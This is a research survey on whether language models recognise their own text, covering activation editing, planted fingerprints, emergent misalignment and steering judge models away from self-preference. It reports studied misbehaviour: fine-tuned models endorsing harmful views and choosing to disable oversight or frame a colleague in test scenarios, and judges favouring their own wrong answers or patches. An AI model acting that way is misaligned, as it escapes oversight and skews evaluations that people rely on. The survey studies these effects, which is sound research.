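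Some evidence suggests that information about content survives in the cache. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier turn, then removed the injection and asked the model about it. When they also gave the model a text explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Without the text, the figures were 0.3% and 0.2%. When they gave the model a list of nine concepts, its intermediate layers often indicated the injected one, but never when it was "bread" or "cats". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injected concept can remain in the cache and make the model more likely to name it, even if the model doesn't recognize that anyone injected it.

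In these experiments, nobody asks a model whether it meant to say something. In Lindsey's prefill test, a matching concept made the model accept the inserted word more often than an unrelated concept did. Neither a general signal that something is wrong nor a general bias toward "yes" can explain this difference, so the concept's content must affect the comparison at some point. The model may still have access only to the result, a signal that the answer does or doesn't fit, and be unable to report what it had planned to say. This would also explain why Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" and then had to make up a reason for it.

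## Strengthening self-recognition by editing activations or fine-tuning

A model's activations can separate its own text from human text far better than its answers do. In several experiments, researchers try to use or close this gap by connecting the activations directly to the answer, planting an extra signal in the text, or training the model to pick out its own writing. A higher score afterward doesn't always mean the model is better at recognizing its own text.

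### Connecting activations to the answer

A 2025 method called *cognitive surgery*, or CoSur, is meant to improve self-recognition in the individual format. Its developers blame the usual poor results on *implicit self-recognition*, by which they mean that the activations encode authorship but the answer doesn't reflect it. (Asvin G. and Lindsey use a similar term for something else, a model's greater certainty when it reads its own text.) CoSur has four steps:

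1. *Extraction.* The model reads texts whose authors are known, and the method records its internal representation h of each.
2. *Subspace construction.* The method finds the 64 directions that best capture the representations of the model's own texts, and another 64 for texts by someone else. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the main directions in a set of vectors.
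3. *Discrimination.* For a new text, the method measures how much of h lies within each set of directions and picks the author whose set captures more.
4. *Editing.* The method pushes h toward the answer that matches this choice.

With V_own and V_other for the two sets of directions, the last two steps are:

E_own = ‖V_ownᵀh‖² and E_other = ‖V_otherᵀh‖²

h′ = h + 100·w_own if E_own is larger, and h′ = h + 100·w_other if it is not

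Here w_own is a unit vector that the network's output layer uses to score the answer "mine", and w_other does the same for "someone else's". Adding a large multiple of w_own makes the model very likely to answer "mine".

CoSur reached average accuracies of 99.00%, 97.69% and 97.13% on three models. Accuracy was lower in the detailed results for another version of the method, where it rose from about 39% to 83% for Qwen3-8B, from 49% to 66% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 49% to 88% for a DeepSeek model of the same size. The texts were answers by human experts, ChatGPT and the three models to questions about medicine, finance, law and other subjects.

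In both versions, the method classifies who wrote the text before it edits anything, and the edit only makes the model state the result. Swapping the two labels would make the model deny its own texts as reliably as it now claims them, and replacing the authorship classifier with a poem detector would make the model claim to have written every poem.

The developers' tests on Qwen fit this reading. When they kept the edit but used a simpler classifier, which compares a text with the average of each group, accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. Another way of constructing the subspaces gave 76%. Raising the edit's strength above 100 barely changed the results, as expected if the model's own inclination no longer mattered and the only remaining errors came from the classifier.

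The recognition therefore comes from an attached classifier that uses the model's representations. This is still useful evidence that those representations contain information about authorship. The classifier also worked on authors it had not seen, with subspaces built from a model's own text and ChatGPT's separating the model's text from that of other models. A comparison with an equally capable model that wrote none of the text would again be useful.

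An edit that improved the model's judgment should also help when the question changes, for instance when the model has to choose among three texts. An edit that only pushes the model toward one answer word can't help in that way. Ackerman and Panickssery's coloring experiment came closer to improving judgment, because it changed how the model represented a text and left the model to work out the answer.

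### Natural traces and planted fingerprints

Ardoin and colleagues use "self-recognition" to mean the near-perfect separation of a model's summaries from human ones that they found in unaltered text. Simple formatting doesn't explain this separation, because accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point when they converted all summaries to lowercase, removed the punctuation and kept only pairs of nearly equal length.

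However, the separation is not specific to the model's own writing. The researchers trained each classifier on one model's activations, using that model's summaries and human ones, then replaced the model's summaries with another model's. The table shows how often the classifiers still distinguished machine text from human text.

| Classifier trained on | Summaries by Ministral-3-8B | Summaries by Llama-3.1-8B | Summaries by Llama-3.2-1B |
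|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.9% | 80.9% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 98.0% | 93.5% |

The Llama-3.1-8B classifier did slightly better on Ministral's summaries than on Llama's own, so it had learned to detect machine-written text. The Ministral classifier was more selective, but not enough to identify Ministral's summaries. If it still classified human summaries almost perfectly, it must have attributed about 62% of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries to Ministral.

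To make a model's text easier to trace, Ardoin and colleagues also changed how the model writes. They steer a middle layer at every generated token, using a random vector at a strength of 5. They set 99.7% of the vector's entries to zero and draw the rest at random between −1 and 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, about 12 of the vector's entries are nonzero. The vector has no intended meaning, and the researchers found no obvious oddities in the text.

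They then generated texts with two vectors and had an unedited copy of the model read them. A small neural network learned to tell from the copy's activations which vector had been active during writing. The network guessed at each token, and its majority guess became the prediction for the whole text. The table gives the F1 scores for these whole-text predictions.

| Model | Answers to questions | Continuations of news articles |
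|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.5% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.3% | 83.8% |

The accuracy of over 98% that Ardoin and colleagues report therefore holds only for the larger models. The method also partly works without a trained classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, checking which vector the activations resembled more gave the right answer for 84.6% of texts. Some of the added direction evidently remains after the model turns activations into words and a copy of the model turns those words back into activations.

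The trace builds up over many words. Guesses at the first few tokens were close to chance, and later ones were much better. Heavy paraphrasing by another program reduced the trained classifier's accuracy from 99.1% to 89.3%. The trace also depends on the architecture. When Ministral wrote the text and the detector used Llama's activations, scores fell to between 51% and 65% (chance is about 50%).

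This fingerprint shows that activations can carry a hidden mark. It is closer to a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets an operator trace a text, and is not self-recognition. Both texts come from the same network and differ only in a vector that the researchers chose, so a model that recognized its own writing should identify both as its own. The reading model also doesn't need to recognize anything, because a separate program with access to its activations gives the answer. Like other secret marks, the fingerprint could be forged by anyone who discovered how it is made, in this case the vector and the layer. It also lowers scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 2% in the Llama models and about 6% in Ministral.

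### Misalignment and the loss of self-recognition

Fine-tuning changes the model that answers the question, so it avoids the main problem with CoSur. But it can affect much more than the trained task. In *emergent misalignment*, for example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. It may endorse harmful ideologies or give manipulative advice, although the training data contained neither.

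Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, examined how this affects self-recognition in GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open-weight model from ByteDance. Their training sets contained insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or unpopular aesthetic preferences. Surprisingly, training on the aesthetic preferences also produced misaligned models, even though such preferences harm nobody.

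The researchers measured self-recognition in the paired format, using news summaries by the model and by Claude. After the harmful fine-tuning, accuracy dropped to close to 50% in every combination except Seed trained on aesthetic preferences.

They also asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times. The original models gave essentially one or two different answers. Most of the misaligned models gave dozens, and often failed to name themselves or their developer. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still described itself correctly, but its self-recognition also fell to near chance. Its self-descriptions became unstable when the researchers told it to reply as a Python string, a format close to its training data.

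Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment disrupts the Assistant's character rather than replacing it with a coherent evil one. Narrow training could also lower self-recognition scores by damaging a model's abilities in general, but one of their controls is evidence against this. In Qwen, training on bad medical advice improved the model's ability to count words but still lowered self-recognition to near chance. The training might still have damaged the model's ability to compare two summaries on any criterion. Asking the same models which summary is longer or more accurate would show whether the damage is specific to judging authorship.

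### Training the model to recognize its text again

Tagade and colleagues next trained the misaligned models on 2,000 pairs of summaries to pick their own by answering "1" or "2". Panickssery and colleagues had found that the same kind of training increased self-preference. Each model's own summaries were written by the exact version being trained, so a misaligned model learned to recognize text it wrote after becoming misaligned.

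For comparison, they trained other copies on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions from MMLU. They measured misalignment with four tests: the error rate on TruthfulQA (a test built around common misconceptions), the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, and whether the models would disable oversight or frame a colleague in two invented scenarios.

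In GPT-4.1 trained on aesthetic preferences, self-recognition training and the three alternatives all nearly eliminated the misalignment. The average score fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the original model. After self-recognition training, the model still had the highest error rate on TruthfulQA, at 0.25 versus 0.12 to 0.15 for the alternatives.

Self-recognition training did worse on Qwen, where it was the weakest of the four, while correct medical and financial advice brought misalignment almost back to its original level. On Seed, it beat the general knowledge questions on all three datasets tested, but correct advice again worked best overall. Self-recognition training does reverse misalignment, but this provides little support for a special link between self-recognition and alignment, since training on correct financial advice works as well or better.

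Retraining on a harmless task does not always reduce misalignment. Tagade and colleagues also trained misaligned Qwen models to count the words in summaries. This reduced the misalignment caused by training on aesthetic preferences and financial advice, but had no effect on the misalignment caused by training on medical advice. They propose that retraining helps when it restores an ability that the harmful training damaged. Training on medical advice had improved word counting, which would explain why retraining on that task did not help.

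The financial case fits this less well, because the damage to word counting was slight but the reversal was large. The researchers suggest that counting practice may have restored other abilities too, but that explanation could fit almost any result. The medical case does show that extra training on a harmless task isn't always enough.

### Prevention and deliberate confusion

The case for self-recognition training is stronger when it comes before the harmful training. Tagade and colleagues tested whether harmless training would protect models against later harmful training. In GPT-4.1, self-recognition training was the only kind of harmless training that improved all four measures. Training on correct advice made the models less willing to disable oversight but raised their errors on TruthfulQA, and training on general knowledge questions had the opposite effects.

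Training on correct financial or medical advice was the best remedy for existing misalignment, but in Qwen it worsened the misalignment produced by later training on risky financial advice. Self-recognition training beforehand left Qwen with the least misalignment in this case. Correct medical advice protected Seed against risky financial advice better than self-recognition training did, but the latter never made misalignment substantially worse.

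The researchers take this consistency as a sign that self-recognition training strengthens the Assistant's character. The comparison lacks an important control, because none of the alternatives in the prevention experiments involved choosing between two summaries. Training a model to pick the longer summary would keep the texts and answer format but remove the question about authorship. Panickssery and colleagues used such a control in 2024, and it changed their models' answers about authorship too. If this control also prevented misalignment, then training would not need to involve self-recognition to have that effect.

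Tagade and colleagues tried to weaken self-recognition directly. They kept the summaries and the question but assigned the correct answer at random, which they call identity-confusion training. This increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed, whether it came before or after fine-tuning on the harmful data. OpenAI's safety checks rejected all the GPT-4.1 models trained this way, so there are no measurements for them.

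This result suggests that losing self-recognition contributes to misalignment, but random labels also train the model to give the wrong answer about half the time. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that incorrect trivia can cause emergent misalignment by itself. Training the model on random answers to a neutral question about the same summaries would show how much of the effect comes from training on wrong answers.

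In another experiment, the researchers removed the system prompt that Qwen's software normally adds, which begins "You are Qwen", during the harmful training. Misalignment fell for all three datasets, and by more than half for financial advice. They argue that the harmful training depends on the model having a well-defined character to disrupt. The model might also have learned to associate bad behavior with conversations that lack the prompt, in which case a test with the prompt would miss some of the misalignment.

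### Models that claim or disown harmful answers

Weckauff and colleagues found that a model with emergent misalignment can be very consistent about which answers are its own, in either of two opposite ways. It should be inconsistent if emergent misalignment only scrambled its sense of what it writes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets and collected its answers to 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. They then showed the model each answer next to an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to produce.

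The original Qwen model wrote the alternatives, with a harmless one for each harmful answer and a harmful one for each harmless answer. After training on risky financial advice, the model chose its own harmful answers 99% of the time, compared with 93% after training on extreme sports advice and 88% after training on bad medical advice. These three models chose their own harmless answers at or below the rate expected by chance. The model trained on insecure code chose 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones. Models trained on bad legal and security advice also tended to choose the alternatives over their own harmful answers.

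The researchers also asked the models whether a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system resembled them more. The models that claimed their harmful answers as their own, which Weckauff and colleagues call coherent personas, picked the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of cases. The other models, which they call inverted personas, never did. The inverted models were no less harmful. When the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, the inverted model trained on security advice gave a harmful answer to 97% of the questions, more than any of the coherent models.

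The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply:

| Training data | Chose its own harmful answers | Chose its own harmless answers | Picked the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 90% | 59% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 81% | 59% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 67% | 57% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 25% | 88% | 1% |
| Security advice | 30% | 71% | 10% |
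| Legal advice | 41% | 65% | 14% |

The harmless figures in the top three rows are each based on only six to eight answers, because the researchers selected the most harmful of ten attempts.

These scores are weak evidence of whether a model can recognize its own text, because the two options always differed in harmfulness. A model that always chose the harmful option would claim all its harmful answers and none of its harmless ones, and one that always chose the harmless option would do the reverse. The Qwen results come close to both extremes. The models seem to choose the answer that suits the character they take themselves to be, much as G.'s pirate and dragon did when they judged each other's summaries.

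This also makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Tagade and colleagues, who used the same Qwen model and found that training on financial or medical advice brought its self-recognition close to chance. Two news summaries usually don't differ in harmfulness, so a model that judges by character has no basis for choosing between them. The findings still conflict over what kind of character remains. The Qwen models that gave scattered answers to "Who are you?" were trained on the same kinds of advice as those that consistently identified with a misaligned AI. A model can apparently become inconsistent about its name and developer while remaining consistent about its values.

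Weckauff and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' activations. In each model, they computed one direction separating harmful from harmless answers and another separating answers in which the model rated itself misaligned from those in which it rated itself aligned. The two directions were almost at right angles in all six Qwen models, which suggests that a model can change its behavior without changing its description of itself. But three of the six had self-descriptions that matched their behavior, so the angle can't explain why only the other three disowned what they had written.

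## Steering a judge model away from favoring its own summaries

A judge model that favors its own text can distort a comparison between models, or a training run that uses its judgments as rewards. One group of researchers tried to remove this bias from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by steering its activations while it compared news summaries. They report that steering reversed up to 97% of the model's biased choices, but also many of its correct ones. Whether editing a representation of authorship can do better depends on what causes self-preference.

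### Recognition, predictability or quality

Panickssery and colleagues hypothesize, based mainly on a correlation, that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose instead that judges favor text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes for a rival's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges they tested.

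They then grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Most judges favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, four of six judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, which suggests that authorship itself had little effect. But the analysis leaves out GPT-4, the most biased judge, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. They also did not vary perplexity experimentally, so the judges may have favored predictable answers for other qualities that judges value more than people do.

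A judge may also favor its own text because that text is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open-weight models judge answers to math, general knowledge and coding problems, which have checkable answers. Models that solved more problems also favored their own answers more, and the answers they favored were mostly correct. When only one of two math answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own in 86% of math comparisons and 73% of general knowledge comparisons.

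Quality therefore explains much of the self-preference in strong models, but not these errors. A judge may make them because it recognizes its own writing, or because it repeats the mistake it made when it first solved the problem. Chen and colleagues found that judges made fewer such errors when they reasoned before giving a verdict. This fits the second explanation, because reasoning gives a model another chance to notice its mistake.

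Authorship labels give more direct evidence that authorship can matter to judges' ratings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated sets of 20 story elements that models had picked from a list of 200. The models' picks followed distinctive patterns, but all the wording came from the list, so the judges could not recognize a model by its prose.

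Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for set quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Labeling a set as the judge's own instead of another model's raised its average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had picked it. Perplexity can't explain this increase, because the sets were identical apart from their labels.

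### What an edit to authorship should change

If a judge model favors its own summaries because it recognizes them, then removing its representation of authorship while it judges should stop it from choosing its own summary when the other one is better. It should still make the choices it got right before, whether for its own summary or the other, because it can still compare their quality.

If low perplexity causes the bias, removing the model's representation of authorship might stop it from claiming its text, but it should still prefer that text unless the edit also changes how predictable the text seems. The edit should also make no difference to the verdict if the model favors its answer because it believes the answer is correct. None of these explanations predicts that the edit will reverse justified and unjustified self-preference at similar rates.

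### Measuring the bias in *Breaking the Mirror*

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 each summarize 1,000 XSUM articles in one sentence per article. They then had Llama choose the better summary in each pair. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the summaries, and discarded pairs in which the order affected the choice.

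One prompt hid who had written the summaries. Another labeled them and also told Llama to consider its "own writing preferences". That instruction makes the results with labels harder to interpret, because a model that favors its own style is then following the prompt.

For N articles, the researchers define the bias as

bias = (1/N) Σ [P(own summary) − P(rival's summary)]

where P is the probability that Llama gives to choosing each summary. If the two probabilities add up to 1, the bias is twice the average probability of choosing its own summary, minus 1. Barzdukas and colleagues report an average of 0.52 with authorship hidden and 0.72 with labels, so the bias was about 0.04 and 0.44 respectively.

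To separate bias from quality, they had three outside models (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) vote on each pair, a method they took from *Beyond the Surface* (2025). The outside judges preferred Llama's summary in 48% of pairs. Comparing their majority vote with Llama's choice gives three groups:

- *Unjustified self-choices*: Llama chose its own summary, but the outside judges preferred GPT-3.5's.
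- *Justified self-choices*: Llama and the outside judges both preferred Llama's summary.
- *Correct choices of the rival*: Llama and the outside judges both preferred GPT-3.5's summary.

The paper leaves out a fourth group, in which Llama chose GPT-3.5's summary but the outside judges preferred Llama's. With authorship hidden, Llama's average probability of choosing its own summary was only four percentage points above the outside judges' rate. Errors in GPT-3.5's favor must therefore have roughly balanced Llama's unjustified choices of its own summaries. An unbiased judge that often disagreed with the outside judges would produce a similar pattern.

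### Two ways to build the vector

Like the self-authorship vector, the *contrastive vector* is a difference between two averages:

v = average of h over unbiased verdicts − average of h over biased verdicts

The researchers recorded the activations h at the last ten tokens. Adding v should push the model toward unbiased verdicts. But Llama had chosen its own summary in every biased verdict. If Llama mainly chose the other summary in the unbiased verdicts, as the paper's term "unbiased agreement" for that group suggests, v also captures the difference between choosing its own summary and choosing the other one.

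For the *optimized vector*, the researchers kept the model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to learn a vector u that minimizes

loss = −log P(rival's summary | u) − log(1 − P(own summary | u))

If Llama puts all its probability on the two summaries, 1 − P(own summary) equals P(rival's summary), and the loss simplifies to −2 log P(rival's summary). Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss from about 4.6 to 0.2.

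The researchers trained this vector on the 20% of unjustified self-choices in which Llama was most confident. The rival's summary was the right choice in all of them, so a vector that made Llama always choose the rival would achieve a low loss, even though it would also make Llama reject its own summary when that one was better.

### All the flip rates

The researchers compared steering with adding a reminder about self-preference to the prompt and with fine-tuning Llama, using direct preference optimization, to match the outside judges' verdicts. The table shows each method's flip rate, the share of verdicts it reversed. Ideally, the rate would be high for unjustified self-choices and low for the other two groups.

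| Method | Unjustified self-choices | Justified self-choices | Correct choices of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Preference fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Optimized vector, authorship labeled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Contrastive vector, authorship labeled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimized vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Contrastive vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |

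Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of unjustified self-choices, but all four also reversed many correct verdicts. When authorship was hidden, the contrastive vector reversed justified self-choices almost as often as unjustified ones. The optimized vector did less damage in that setting but still reversed about half the correct verdicts. When authorship was labeled, the optimized vector reversed around 80% of the correct verdicts and left most of the unjustified self-choices unchanged.

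The row for the reminder is probably partly wrong. The prompt warned Llama about self-preference but told it to choose its own summary if that summary was objectively better. According to the row, this prompt reversed every justified choice of its own summary and no unjustified one. For that to happen, Llama would have had to distinguish the two groups perfectly and then change only the correct choices.

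The last two figures make more sense as the share of verdicts that stayed the same. If so, the reminder changed none of Llama's choices of its own summaries and reversed 12% of its correct choices of the rival's. Either way, the reminder didn't correct any of Llama's unjustified choices of its own summaries.

### A worked example

The effect on overall accuracy depends on the size of each group. Suppose Llama gives 100 verdicts, of which 30 are unjustified self-choices, 40 are justified self-choices and 30 are correct choices of the rival. This mix is invented and ignores the fourth group. The table shows how many verdicts in each group are correct before and after two of the interventions, with authorship hidden.

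| Group | Before | Contrastive steering | Preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 unjustified self-choices | 0 | 29.1 | 14.7 |
| 40 justified self-choices | 40 | 5.2 | 35.6 |
| 30 correct choices of the rival | 30 | 23.1 | 27.6 |
| Total correct | 70 | 57.4 | 77.9 |

Steering with the contrastive vector corrects about 29 errors but introduces about 42 new ones, while fine-tuning corrects about 15 and introduces about 7. The optimized vector does better, with 65 correct verdicts, but is still less accurate than no steering. If the other two groups of verdicts kept their 4-to-3 ratio, contrastive steering would raise accuracy only if the judge had unjustifiably chosen its own summary in more than 38% of the original verdicts.

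Before steering, Llama chooses its own summary 70 times, although that summary is better in only 40 cases. After contrastive steering, it chooses its own 13 times, which is a bias against its own summaries about as large as the original bias toward them.

An average can hide such damage. In the actual experiment with authorship hidden, the optimized vector moved Llama's average probability of choosing its own summary from 0.52 to 0.50, closer to the outside judges' 0.48, but also reversed about half of Llama's correct verdicts.

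The advantage of fine-tuning may be smaller than it appears. The researchers trained Llama on all the examples from the three groups, so its training data may have included the correct verdicts for the test pairs.

It is also doubtful whether the unjustified self-choices were errors. Human raters checked 283 of the outside judges' decisions. They agreed with the judges on 84.7% of the justified self-choices and 90.5% of the correct choices of the rival, but on only 43.8% of the unjustified self-choices. Unless the raters called many pairs ties, they agreed with Llama in more than half of the checked cases that the paper counts as bias.

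If the human raters are treated as correct, Llama would start the worked example with about 78 correct verdicts, falling to about 45 after contrastive steering and 71 after fine-tuning. This calculation assumes that there were no ties and that an intervention was equally likely to reverse a verdict whether or not the raters agreed with it. Under these assumptions, even fine-tuning makes the judge worse, because it trains Llama to copy outside judges that are less reliable on these pairs.

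### A direction for choosing the other text

Steering along a direction that represented "choose the other text" would reverse nearly all self-choices, justified or not, and change few choices of the rival's summary. The contrastive vector fits this pattern. It flipped 97% and 87% of the two kinds of self-choice, and 23% of the choices of the rival's summary. If it had only removed Llama's recognition of its own summaries, it should have left more of the justified self-choices unchanged.

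The pattern rules out a vector that simply reverses every verdict, because such a vector would reverse choices of GPT-3.5's summaries as often as choices of Llama's. The contrastive vector's effect must therefore depend on some consistent difference between the two models' summaries, which could be authorship but could also be length, style or something else.

Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that justified and unjustified self-preference may lie along different directions, or that a single direction can't capture them. They also acknowledge that position bias interfered with their results even though they swapped the order of the summaries. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) makes this concern more plausible because, in four judges, activations recorded before the verdict predicted whether swapping the order would change it. A vector built from similar activations could therefore also contain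 information about position.

A better vector would come from comparing Llama's unjustified choices of its own summary with its justified ones. Llama made the same choice in both groups, so that choice could not account for the difference between them. If steering along this vector corrected the unjustified choices without reversing the justified ones, the case for a direction specific to bias would be much stronger.

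Four of the researchers had found the bias much harder to remove in an earlier experiment on the same Llama model. *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs* (Nguyen, Barzdukas and colleagues, 2025) used 100-word summaries and removed nuisance directions from its vectors, as Ackerman and Panickssery had done. The best vector, from layer 12, made Llama switch to its own summary in about 85% of cases where it had chosen GPT-3.5's, but subtracting it removed only about 26% of the biased choices. Vectors from layers 14 to 16 could increase self-preference but not reduce it, although *Breaking the Mirror* later reduced it using layer 14.

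The earlier post described plans to test the vectors on unrelated tasks and to project them out of the activations. *Breaking the Mirror* reports neither test, so it remains unclear whether Llama relies on any of these directions without steering.

### How much of the bias is self-preference?

A judge that can't tell which of two summaries is better will choose its own inferior summary about half the time, even if it has no bias. Most of the researchers behind *Breaking the Mirror* later developed a way to account for this. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replace the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer to the same question by another model. The rival's answer stays the same. They then calculate

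surplus = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses the other model's inferior answer)

On a set of 500 math problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, which was 20.0 percentage points more than the roughly 34% it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave its own wrong answers an average of 32.9%, which was 4.7 points less than it gave those of other models.

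Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. On XSUM, one of the datasets behind Panickssery and colleagues' hypothesis, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 47.2%, which was 22.8 points lower than the average it gave other models' inferior summaries.

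Some judges still had a large surplus. For example, Llama-3.3-70B's was 23.3 points on general knowledge questions. The overall findings were similar when the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so agreement with the answer probably doesn't explain all of the surplus. But two inferior answers can differ in quality, especially in summaries, where other models decide which one is better.

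Reasoning had helped in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but it gave mixed results under this stricter test and often made Qwen models more biased. Roytburg and colleagues argue that steering vectors also need training examples selected with such a baseline. Many of Llama's unjustified choices of its own summaries in *Breaking the Mirror* may have been close calls. A vector trained on them could shift close calls toward the rival's summary instead of removing Llama's preference for its own text.

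A direct test of the recognition hypothesis would edit a representation of authorship and then measure this surplus. Two papers from 2026 each report half of that experiment. G. steered a larger Llama model's claims of authorship but did not measure which texts it preferred, while Roytburg and colleagues measured preference but did not edit activations. If researchers made a judge stop claiming its own text and the surplus disappeared without a loss of accuracy, that would be good evidence that recognition causes the bias. If the surplus remained, something else would have to be causing it.

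### Rewording text to disguise its author

Researchers can also try to keep a judge from recognizing its own writing by changing the text. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices. The models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. Another model disguised the judge's own answer by replacing two words in the explanation with synonyms.

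The table shows results for four of the nine judges. Accuracy covers only pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, while self-recognition covers all pairs.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Self-recognition before | Self-recognition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
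| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

These improvements are small compared with a 97% flip rate, but the method does far less damage. Overall accuracy, which includes the pairs where the judge's own answer was correct, rose for six of the nine judges, and the changes across all nine ranged from −2.8 to +5.4. Mahbub and Feng contrast this with *Breaking the Mirror*, where they say steering reversed roughly half of the choices in which the judge rightly preferred its own text. The four vectors in that paper reversed between 47% and 93% of those choices, so "roughly half" is true only of the least damaging one.

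Worse writing probably doesn't explain the effect. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered versions of 500 answers. Judges also reacted more strongly to synonyms in their own answers than to synonyms in other models' answers.

But perplexity could explain the effect just as well as recognition does. Replacing a word that a model chose tends to raise the text's perplexity for that model, probably by more than it does for other models. The changes in recognition also don't match the gains in accuracy very well. Mistral's accuracy improved the most, although its self-recognition was already very low and fell by only about one point.

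Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove differences in style by having each judge paraphrase the rival's answer. Both self-recognition and unjustified self-preference increased instead. If perplexity alone explained these effects, they should have decreased, because the paraphrase should make the rival's answer more predictable to the judge. The researchers conclude that when both answers have the same style, the judge picks the one it agrees with. If so, a judge may identify an answer as its own because it agrees with it, which reverses the cause and effect in the recognition hypothesis.

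Style may still have mattered in another test, in which the researchers paired the judge's wrong option with an explanation written by the rival, and the rival's correct option with one written by the judge. The three larger models became more likely to choose the correct option. They may have favored their own style, or they may have written better explanations.

Rewording also helped with code, where the researchers could run tests to confirm that a restyled program still worked. When Llama-3.3-70B had written a faulty program and GPT-3.5 a correct one, restyling the faulty program raised Llama's accuracy as a judge from 22.7% to 54.5%. Llama's self-recognition barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%, so weaker recognition can't explain the improvement.

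Changing a judge's prompt can reduce self-preference without altering the texts. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. To measure the bias, it subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that did not include the judge's own answers. Asking judges to compare one aspect of quality at a time, instead of giving an overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The method requires only a different prompt, so developers can also use it with commercial models whose activations they can't access.

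## Judging the same action more leniently in the assistant turn

To measure self-attribution bias, Khullar and colleagues had models rate the same action in different parts of a conversation, so a preference for its style or quality can't explain differences in the ratings. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the assistant's turn, especially if they had produced it themselves.

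The bias matters most when a model's rating determines whether an action goes ahead, for instance when a coding agent reviews its own patch (a proposed change to a program) before submitting it.

### Three formats and two origins

Khullar and colleagues used three formats. With a code patch, they work like this:

- *Same turn*: the user asks the model to write a patch and rate it, and the model does both in one response.
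- *Previous turn*: the patch appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it.
- *Fresh context*: a new conversation starts with a user's message that contains the patch and asks for a rating, by default without naming an author. This is the baseline.

The format only implies who took an action, so the researchers separately varied who actually took it. They had models rate their own actions, then replaced those actions with ones from another source and had the models rate these too.

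They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software. Other tasks simulated email and computer use.

### Failing patches gain the most

In the main coding test, GPT-5 rated the correctness of its own patches, and the software's tests showed which patches worked. The researchers summarize the ratings with the AUROC, the probability that a random passing patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every passing patch was rated above every failing one, and guessing gives 0.5.

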